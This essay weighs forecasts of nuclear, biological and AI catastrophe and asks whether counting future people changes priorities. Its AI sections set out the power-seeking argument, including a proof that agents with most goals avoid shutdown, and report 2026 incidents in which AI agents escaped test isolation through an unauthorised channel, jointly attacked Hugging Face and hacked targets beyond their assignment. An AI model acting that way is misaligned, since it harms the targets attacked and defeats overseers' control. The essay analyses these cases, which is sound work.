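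A serious argument for developing advanced AI quickly is that delay could harm people alive today. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a slowdown delays it by a year. Then 6 million people would die whom AI would have saved. If we count only people now alive, the delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by at least 0.075 percentage points. If we also count future people, using Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of their number, a cut of six millionths of a percentage point would be enough. Someone who counts future people would therefore accept the delay for a much smaller gain in safety, so the charge of sacrificing the living has some force here. However, the figures are invented, and anyone who thinks the danger from AI is anywhere near Ord's 10% could easily justify a year's delay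 for the sake of the living alone.

Singer's answer to the administration is notable because he has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He says he has never been an AI doomer, but he thinks preventing extremely grave harm from AI, even short of extinction, is no longer a long-term issue. He points to Bill Gates's recent warning that AI could cause a billion deaths. Singer is alarmed that Trump is making AI safety a partisan matter, as he did with climate change, because countries will have to cooperate to reduce either danger.

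The Economist was more ambivalent. In a leader that Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, it called the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It praised effective altruists for predicting the rapid progress of AI and said they had a point about the risks. It also warned that nobody can weigh the interests of trillions of future people with any accuracy, and that those who try may lose sight of the dignity of individuals. It mainly feared that a small group in Silicon Valley would come to believe only they could be trusted with AI. Cremer and Kemp had raised much the same worry from within the study of existential risk.

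The critics on the left have not welcomed the administration as an ally. David Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, mocks Trump's attack as an attempt to protect share prices and insists that the movement has far worse faults than pessimism about AI. The two sides also disagree about why the AI industry talks about catastrophe. Kaspersen and Wallach suspect that investors do it to avoid regulation, whereas Sacks says that companies such as Anthropic do it to bring about regulation that will hurt their competitors.

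Crary and Trump also want opposite things from government. Crary wants it to address the harms AI companies are causing now and to keep private money out of politics, journalism and education. Trump has promised not to hinder the industry at all. If Congress voted on a law to slow the building of larger AI systems, Crary would probably side with many longtermists because of her concern for workers and energy use.

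## How likely nuclear, biological and AI catastrophes are

President Trump calls the fear of AI a hoax, while Toby Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. People who disagree that much about a danger will rank it differently, whatever they think about future generations.

Values seem to explain little of this disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable,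 but LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with dangerous AI, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody could control a superintelligence forever. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the same pattern appears when researchers bring experts together to argue.

### Estimating what has never happened

No event has killed 5 billion people, so nobody can calculate the odds of one by counting past cases. People who study nuclear war instead use formal models, scenarios, wargames and surveys, all of which have limitations, according to the Harvard Kennedy School.

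The most vivid evidence comes from near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and a series of declassified false alarms. They show that nuclear war could have happened, but we have to guess how close each incident came. We can infer surprisingly little from the fact that war never followed. If the risk had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since then would have been 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 93%. The record is good evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but it barely helps us choose between the two lower figures.

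Another method is to extrapolate from smaller disasters, since disasters usually become rarer with size in a fairly regular way. Suppose one kind of disaster kills a million people once a decade. We should expect one 5,000 times larger, killing 5 billion, every 50,000 years if frequency falls in proportion to size, but about every 700 years if it falls with the square root of size. A short list of past disasters may fit both curves, and neither accounts for new technology.

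Causal models break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Ord gets his 10% for AI from a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six steps. The first four gave a 14% chance that AI systems would seek power in ways that do enormous damage by 2070 (65% × 80% × 40% × 65%). The other two reduced this to a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%. The result of a long chain is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 60% each give 5%. The method also misses any route to disaster that the modeller did not think of.

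The wording of a survey question can determine the answer. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discussed a case in which members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction when asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples of rare events. An employee of the institute thought experts would be less suggestible but could not say by how much.

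### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran its own tournament from June to October 2022 to get better estimates. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, read each other's arguments and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

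Nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast of extinction, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. But the researcher Rose Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

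In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in population to below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. This table compares the medians for each danger with Ord's estimates. The experts in the table are specialists in the danger concerned.

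| | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |

Ord also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, and from unforeseen dangers caused by human activity at 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics. His figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, so they should be somewhat higher than the tournament's. But the broader definition cannot explain why his estimate for engineered pandemics is about 300 times the superforecasters'.

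Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Some of the reasons were practical. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and participants complained of slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey recalled that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, but he would have preferred to focus on when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly.

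The experts were also an unusual group, so it would be a mistake to treat their medians as the view of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend months forecasting it. McCluskey noticed no substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met.

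In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together to find out why. After hearing each other's best arguments, the worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

### How the forecasts have fared

By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On three standard tests of language models, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models achieved, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had put the chance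 of this happening by then at 9%, and superforecasters at 2%.

The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress may not mean that they also underestimated the danger. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the reported cost of training GPT-4, $63 million, had already exceeded their median forecast of $35 million for 2024. But he doubted that faster progress would change their minds much, because most of them already expected human-level AI by 2100. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070 raised their median estimate of extinction from about 0.2% to only 1%, while specialists on the same assumption went from 2% to 6%. The two groups therefore disagree more about what powerful AI would do than about whether it is coming.

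Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple forecast that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The results so far are good evidence that people should expect faster progress in AI, but they don't show whose estimates of extinction risk are more reliable.

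### Nuclear war

The explosions in a full-scale nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. To kill billions, the war would probably have to cause a famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall would drop far enough to ruin most harvests. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people on average.

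Scientists disagree about this "nuclear winter", mainly over how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues projected more than 5 billion deaths. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet for years. Critics replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel for the fires. Nobody can test these projections by experiment, and large wildfires are only a rough guide to how cities would burn.

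Shulman forecasts fewer deaths than Rodriguez because he assumes a smaller nuclear exchange, a lower chance of severe cooling, and more success in feeding people through emergency measures during the famine. His forecast is still in the billions, according to Shulman and Thornley.

Estimates of the chance of such a war are hard to compare because people define it differently. Open Nuclear Network (2024) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. The last column below converts each published figure to the chance over a century, assuming a constant yearly risk.

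| Source | Event | Published estimate | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 5% in 100 years | 5% |
| Shulman and Thornley | Full-scale nuclear war | about 3% in 100 years | 3% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | Two countries use at least 50 weapons each, or three use at least 10 | 11% before 2070 | 23% |
| Rodriguez | Nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.38% a year | 32% |
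| Martin Hellman | The same, after a crisis like Cuba's | 0.02% to 0.5% a year | 2% to 39% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 22% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters | More than a tenth of humanity killed | 4% by 2100 | 5% |

Three of the other published estimates imply more than four times Ord's 5% over a century, although Shulman and Thornley describe his figure as roughly in line with other estimates. Different definitions explain some of this gap, since a war that stopped after a few explosions would count for Rodriguez but not for Ord. Two panels of superforecasters gave nearly the same yearly risk for events whose death tolls differ about eightyfold, although the smaller event should be noticeably more likely, so their answers may be less precise than they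 look.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% but the existential risk from one at 0.1%, because he thinks only about one such war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. Superforecasters similarly consider extinction by nuclear war about 54 times less likely than a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. People in remote or well-supplied places would probably survive even a severe famine, and Ord expects them to rebuild.

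In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting exercise, participants put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, about the same as their estimate of the annual risk during the Cold War. They thought the most likely way for a war to go nuclear was an accident or a response to a false alarm. No such war began, but this hardly tests their estimate, which implied a 99.65% chance of that outcome.

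New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's forces. Inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. All the estimates in the table predate the expiry. With larger arsenals, more cities would burn in a war, and governments that know less about each other's forces may prepare for the worst. These are reasons to raise the estimates somewhat, but we can't derive new figures from them.

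### Engineered pandemics

A disease that killed billions of people would have to be both very contagious and very deadly. Natural diseases have come close to each extreme. COVID-19 reached almost every community on Earth, and untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why a laboratory could not combine the two properties. Laboratories have accidentally released pathogens, and many countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass deaths with biological agents but lacked the skill.

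Past plagues are some guide to the danger from natural pathogens. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, says that participants in the XPT forecasting tournament usually found that about once every 300 years, a disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. That rate implies a 20% to 24% chance of another such pandemic by 2100. Superforecasters lowered this to about 4% and biorisk experts to 8%, mostly because of modern medicine.

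Engineered pathogens have no comparable record, and participants disagreed most about the worst outcomes.

| Engineered pathogen kills, by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
| More than 10% of humanity | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nearly everyone (fewer than 5,000 left) | 1% | 0.01% |

If we take these medians at face value, the experts think that an engineered plague able to kill a tenth of humanity has about a one in three chance of killing nearly everyone, while superforecasters put the chance at about one in 80. Only seven biorisk experts answered the last two questions, so the expert figure is uncertain. The organisers feared that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so they asked those two questions only in surveys and kept them out of the team discussions, which meant that nobody had to defend an answer to someone who disagreed.

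Other forecasts leave the question open. Metaculus users give a 7.6% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen will reduce the world population by at least a tenth, more than nine times the superforecasters' figure for roughly the same event. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people, and 2% for one that causes human extinction.

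The best sceptical argument is that few attackers would have a motive to use a contagious disease. An army cannot aim it, and it may come back to kill the army's own soldiers and citizens. Many tournament participants could not see why a government would prefer it to bombs or poisons. Biorisk experts expected several biological attacks by 2050 that each kill at least 1,000 people, but their median forecast for the number of attacks that kill 100,000 was zero. A weak state might still want such a weapon as a deterrent, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would not care that it cannot be aimed. Few such groups have existed, so the risk depends largely on how many people can build the weapon.

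AI could increase that number. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work relevant to making a virus, 77 of them with help from AI models. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core task, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But it tested models from mid-2025, and with so few successes it could not rule out that AI had doubled or halved the success rate.

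Anthropic has since reported a more worrying result, writing in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. The reported uplift is consistent with the trial, because an experienced team already has the manual skills that the novices lacked and may benefit more from expert advice. But this is a company's assessment of its own product, and unlike the trial, it does not measure how many people succeed in a laboratory.

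### AI

An AI system could kill billions of people with weapons that already exist. Tournament participants mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and some added technologies that an advanced AI might invent. Sceptics answered that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves with AI systems of their own. The worried participants replied that humans would have to stop every attempt, because one success might be enough.

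Published estimates for AI vary more than those for the other dangers. Hadshar lists one of 0.0005% by 2120. Alexander's estimate was 33% before he considered the tournament and between 20% and 25% afterwards, and he admitted that he could not make himself believe anything lower. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Only about 17% of those invited replied, and answers to an earlier survey had changed implausibly with small changes in wording. The 5% figure is therefore a poor measure of the risk, although the survey does show that concern is common among the people who build AI.

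#### The argument from power-seeking

The main argument for expecting an AI takeover is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system with the goal of curing a disease or making money will do better with more resources, and will fail if someone switches it off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith's six-step argument relies on it. He argues that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that seem attractive to use. He also argues that some of the dangerous agents will seek power over humans, that they will end up disempowering all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

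Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument needs a much stronger claim than its defenders have established. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might not pursue power just because power is useful, and an AI that pursues some power might not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Defenders have to show that many AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept that outcome.

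They often reply that developers cannot specify exactly what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, only for it to give everyone tumours to test treatments. Real systems have made similar mistakes on a small scale. One system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks such cases depend on very simple systems or crude instructions. When he gave Russell's instruction to GPT-4o and asked whether it would infect people, the model refused and explained why.

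Defenders can also cite a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain class of simple models, most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can shut itself down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that gives it a choice of two others. Of all the ways to assign a high, a medium and a low reward to the three outcomes, two-thirds put the high reward in the room. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would therefore usually avoid shutdown.

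Thorstad's best reply is that developers do not choose goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but this does not make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her. He also replaces shutdown in the model with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most goals favour going there. If a clever agent would see that counting sheep is no better than shutdown, then counting outcomes is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

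These are strong objections to the claim that almost any advanced AI would seek to rule the world. They do not show that the risk is low, and Thorstad offers no probability of his own. Even if most possible systems are not dangerous, one sufficiently powerful system with bad goals might be enough for a takeover, and training might produce one even if it does not select systems at random. His conversation with GPT-4o is also weak evidence, because a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it during a long task.

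#### The incidents of summer 2026

A month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents escaped from the test that Singer describes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

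Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September, The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a version of the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 6.3%.

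The Hugging Face attack is the clearest real case so far, though on a small scale, of what the power-seeking argument predicts. Agents with a narrow goal gained unauthorised access because it helped them pursue that goal, and large numbers of them cooperated. The attack also casts doubt on the hope that language models will behave well because they understand what people want. OpenAI did not realise until a week after the attack that its own agents were probably responsible.

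None of this comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity. The developers had asked the agents to work on hacking problems, so their hacking is not surprising. The hacking was aimed at learning about a test, and METR did not conclude that the agents were seeking lasting control over anyone. The 29.2% figure comes from a simulation without the usual safeguards. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents support the claim that AI agents will sometimes pursue power, but not that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

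These cases should still change how worried people are, some more than others. Someone who thought that AI agents would stay within their instructions, or that developers could easily contain them, now has less reason for a very low estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely because humans would notice and fight back should change their estimate less, since people did discover the attack and stop it. A more capable system might do more before anyone noticed, but we cannot work out how much more from these cases.

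### Which ranking survives

Ord, the specialists and the superforecasters all rank AI as the danger most likely to end humanity. Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at only 0.38%, but that is about five times their estimate for nuclear war. This ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so many of them disagree more about the overall level of risk than about which risks are greatest.

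There is no agreement on whether biological risk or nuclear war ranks second. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 30 times that from nuclear war, while superforecasters put it at a seventh. Williams reports that every group in the tournament thought biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction. But the specialists' estimates for their own fields were higher for engineered pathogens (1%) than for nuclear war (0.55%).

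Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century, ahead of AI at 2.13% and engineered pathogens in third place. For the period to 2030, they put nuclear war at 0.5%, 50 times the 0.01% they gave AI. These forecasts date from 2022, and AI would rank first for the century if its figure doubled. Alexander noted that Metaculus users had raised their estimate for an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% within about a year. If superforecasters had raised theirs in proportion, it would have been about 5%. But when the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

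The categories also overlap. If an AI helped terrorists make a virus, or broke into a system that controls nuclear weapons, the deaths could count under two headings. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's criticisms might still think AI is dangerous because it makes the other dangers worse. In that case, some of the most useful work on AI would also be work on pandemics and nuclear war.

Participants in the tournament also said how they would divide resources among these dangers. Given an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers, both experts and superforecasters assigned the largest share to AI. But when asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything, superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI deserved less money in total than nuclear war but was more underfunded.

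## Whether counting future people changes the ranking

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Someone who wants to protect people alive today might therefore give priority to preventing nuclear war, while someone who mainly wants humanity to have a future would give priority to reducing the risk from AI.

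Alexander thinks longtermists do reach different conclusions from thoughtful people with shorter horizons, but "pretty rarely, in ways that rarely affect real practice". His exceptions are projects that would raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, which compounds over centuries, and efforts to gradually improve a civilisation's values. He rarely sees longtermists work on either unless they also expect results soon. Most of the longtermists he knows expect AI to destroy or transform civilisation within a hundred years, so they plan over the same period as people with shorter horizons.

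### A disagreement over small chances

Alexander poses a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty and taking a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill 10 billion. Someone who counts only the living is indifferent between the two, and would choose to relieve poverty if the chance were any lower. A longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, would still choose to try to prevent the war until the chance fell below about one in a million.

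Alexander's chance to help a billion people is hypothetical, but the example works just as well with fewer people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, as he assumes, lifting a million people out of it is worth 100,000 deaths averted, and so is a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the war. Whatever the size of the poverty programme, this longtermist will accept a chance 10,000 times smaller than the other donor will. The two disagree whenever the real chance falls between the smallest chances they would each accept, which could happen often.

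MacAskill, who called any agreement between the two sides "a very fragile state of affairs", did accept that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. What worried him was a movement that recruited people by warning them about extinction and never mentioned the long-term future. He thought it could go wrong in three ways:

- It might neglect other threats to the long-term future, such as people using a well-controlled AI to lock in bad values.
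- Its recruits might decide that AI could do wonders for them personally, consider the danger small by comparison, and try to speed AI up.
- AI progress might slow down. The recruits would then drift away instead of moving to the next most important longtermist problem, and the people who had raised the alarm would lose credibility.

AI progress has not slowed, and forecasters have mostly underestimated it. A bigger problem for Alexander is that some recruits may want to speed AI up. Suppose that someone with 40 years to live believes that advanced AI would give them 1,000 more. If they care only about their expected years of life, they should prefer building it to never building it, even if it has a 95% chance of killing them. Few people value every extra year equally, and most would want the builders to take some care. But anyone who is old or ill has a strong reason to oppose a long delay,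 whereas a longtermist loses little if the benefits arrive 20 years later for someone else. Counting future people can therefore reverse a person's conclusion about how fast to build AI, which governments and companies are arguing about now.

### Nuclear war against AI

Shulman and Thornley identify three ways in which a government guided by strong longtermism would spend differently from one guided by cost-benefit analysis. It would give nuclear war a lower priority, pay for things that hardly benefit anyone alive today, and have a larger budget.

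The difference over nuclear war follows from Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% and of an AI catastrophe at 10%, a ratio of 1 to 2. But he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI, a ratio of 1 to 100.

Suppose that a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk of nuclear war or 0.1% of the risk from AI. The nuclear spending would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, five times as much as the AI spending. It would reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, a tenth as much as the AI spending. If the two disasters would kill similar numbers of people, a donor who counts only the living should choose the nuclear work and a longtermist should choose AI. Both should choose AI if the percentage of nuclear risk removed were less than twice the percentage of AI risk removed, and both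 should choose the nuclear work if it were more than 100 times as large.

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for longtermists to care more about nuclear war than the 0.1% estimate would warrant. A damaged world would be more vulnerable to other catastrophes, and the societies that emerged from the war might shape the future badly. If one in ten full-scale wars led to an existential catastrophe in these ways, Ord's ratio would be 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 100, which would narrow the disagreement but not end it.

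The disagreement concerns a small part of their $400 billion package, since they allow at most $10 billion for nuclear risk. They expect that moving this money elsewhere would hardly change existential risk, because the government would already have funded the best work on AI and pandemics. However, they also allow only $10 billion for AI, so moving all the nuclear money there would double the AI budget.

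### Refuges

The clearest disagreement is over pure longtermist goods such as refuges, which Shulman and Thornley imagine as large, well-equipped shelters. A refuge could save only a small fraction of the people alive today, but those survivors might be enough to rebuild civilisation.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two valuations can differ. Suppose a $10 billion refuge holds 10,000 people, and there is a 2% chance this decade of a disaster that would kill them if they were outside it. The refuge then saves 200 people in expectation, at $50 million each. That is too expensive for a government that values a life at $7 million, and far too expensive for a charity. Now suppose that one in twenty such disasters would kill everyone outside the refuge, and that the refuge would then give humanity a one in ten chance of recovering. The refuge therefore reduces the risk of extinction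 by 0.01 percentage points. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, that reduction is worth 10 billion lives, at $1 each.

No plausible correction to these numbers would make a refuge a good way to protect the public. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens' altruistic willingness to pay determine how much is spent on refuges. They expect a modest sum to achieve most of what a strong longtermist wants, because the first refuges would do more good than later ones.

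### The size of the budget

Shulman and Thornley expect a larger budget to make little difference to existential risk, because returns diminish. In their pathogen example, the first measure removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and the second only 0.25. We can extend the example to many such measures, each costing $10 billion and halving the remaining risk of extinction. The table shows how many of them two donors and a government would fund, starting from a 1% risk. Both donors compare each measure with a charity that saves a life for $4,500. The government counts only Americans, values each life at $7 million, and discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years.

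| Buyer | Measures funded | Total cost | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor who counts only people now alive | 5 | $50 billion | 0.03% |
| US government | 10 | $100 billion | 0.001% |
| Longtermist donor who expects 100 trillion future people | 18 | $180 billion | 0.000004% |

The longtermist spends $80 billion more than the government and removes only another thousandth of a percentage point of risk. Shulman and Thornley expect this pattern. The longtermist would still think the money well spent, because on the restricted estimate that reduction is worth about a billion lives.

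The gap is small here because effective measures stay cheap. If the fourth measure cost $1 trillion instead, the government would stop after three, and the longtermist would still buy the fourth. The gap in risk would then be at least 0.06 percentage points, more than 60 times as large as before. Whether Shulman and Thornley are right depends on how many measures are effective but very expensive. They suggest that countries could share the cost of some of these measures, which would narrow the gap. One of their examples is replacing fossil fuels, which might not be worth the cost to any single country. They think replacing them would also reduce existential risk, because climate change could provoke conflict and leave humanity less able to withstand other disasters.

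### A government's test and a donor's test

The table also shows that a donor who counts only the living would stop spending well before the government does, even though the donor cares about everyone in the world and the government counts only Americans. This is because the donor can save lives wherever it is cheapest, which is in poor countries, and saving a life there costs a tiny fraction of what Americans will pay to protect themselves.

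Those prices have changed little since Greaves and MacAskill used a figure of $4,000. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for bednets. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million directed to programmes that GiveWell expects to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, although some of the money went to programmes with other aims.

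Alexander calculated in 2022 that a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction would save 7,000 lives in expectation, and that global health charities would need about $30 million to save as many. With 8 billion people and GiveWell's recent costs, the charities would need between $28 million and $44 million. He doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million to cut the risk by only one in a million, because nobody can reliably calculate such small effects and because he thought the money could probably achieve much more.

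Shulman and Thornley are in effect asking for more than that. Their $400 billion package reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so each one-in-a-million reduction costs $400 million, about 13 times Alexander's price. Neither they nor Alexander makes this comparison, and it makes the package look slightly better than it should, because a catastrophe by their definition might kill only 5 billion people. The next table shows the cost of saving a life, without discounting. Its last row assumes that a tenth of the catastrophes prevented would have been existential.

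| What one counts | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Package, Americans only | $2.2 million |
| Package, everyone alive | $80,000 |
| Package, everyone alive, if it cuts the risk by 0.5pp | $16,000 |
| GiveWell's top charities | $3,500–$5,500 |
| Package, with 100 trillion future people | $40 |

The package is good value for a government that values each American life at $7 million or more, since it costs $2.2 million per American life saved. It is a poor choice for a donor concerned with lives worldwide, because it costs $80,000 per life and the same money could save about 18 people through charities at $4,500 each. Even if the package achieves the larger cut of 0.5 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, saving a life this way costs about three times as much as through the charities. The package becomes the better choice only for someone who, like a longtermist,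 thinks preventing a catastrophe is many times more valuable than preventing the deaths alone.

The individual parts differ widely from these averages. To match a charity that saves a life for $4,500, the AI spending would have to remove about 4% of the decade's risk from AI, and the nuclear spending about 9% of the risk of nuclear war. Both thresholds are much harder to meet than the government's test, which the AI spending passes by removing one part in 700 of the AI risk. The biological spending could not match the charity just by preventing engineered pandemics that kill 5 billion people. Even if its nearly $300 billion eliminated that risk for the decade, each life saved would cost about $20,000 on Ord's estimate. For a donor of this kind, its value would have to come mostly from preventing smaller pandemics.

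### Does the priority depend on future people?

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, had already tried to work out whether a donor who ignored future generations would prioritize existential risk. He was suspicious of the convenient conclusion that people should work on the same problem whether or not they cared about future generations. His cost estimates counted only people now alive and converted benefits to animals into human lives.

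| Cause | Cost per life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

On these figures, AI is 12 times as cost-effective as global health, which seems to support Alexander. But Lifland thought the estimates for existential risks could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or more, so he treated the causes as roughly equal. For AI, he used an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk, and guessed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years. Nobody has measured either number. He suspected people who work on AI risk may overestimate their chances of reducing it, because optimism keeps them motivated.

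His ranking of the other two dangers is even less secure. On his assumptions about pandemics, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme would cost about $104,000 per life saved. Lifland considered this too pessimistic and used about a hundredth of that cost. He called nuclear war equally tractable, but used a tenth of the original programme cost for it. If he had treated the two alike, saving a life from nuclear war would cost $125, and nuclear war would come first in the table. If he had also used Ord's 5% for the chance of nuclear war, instead of 40%, the cost would be $1,000 and nuclear war would tie with pandemics. A ranking based on people now alive is no more certain than a longtermist one, because it depends on the same guesses about what money can achieve.

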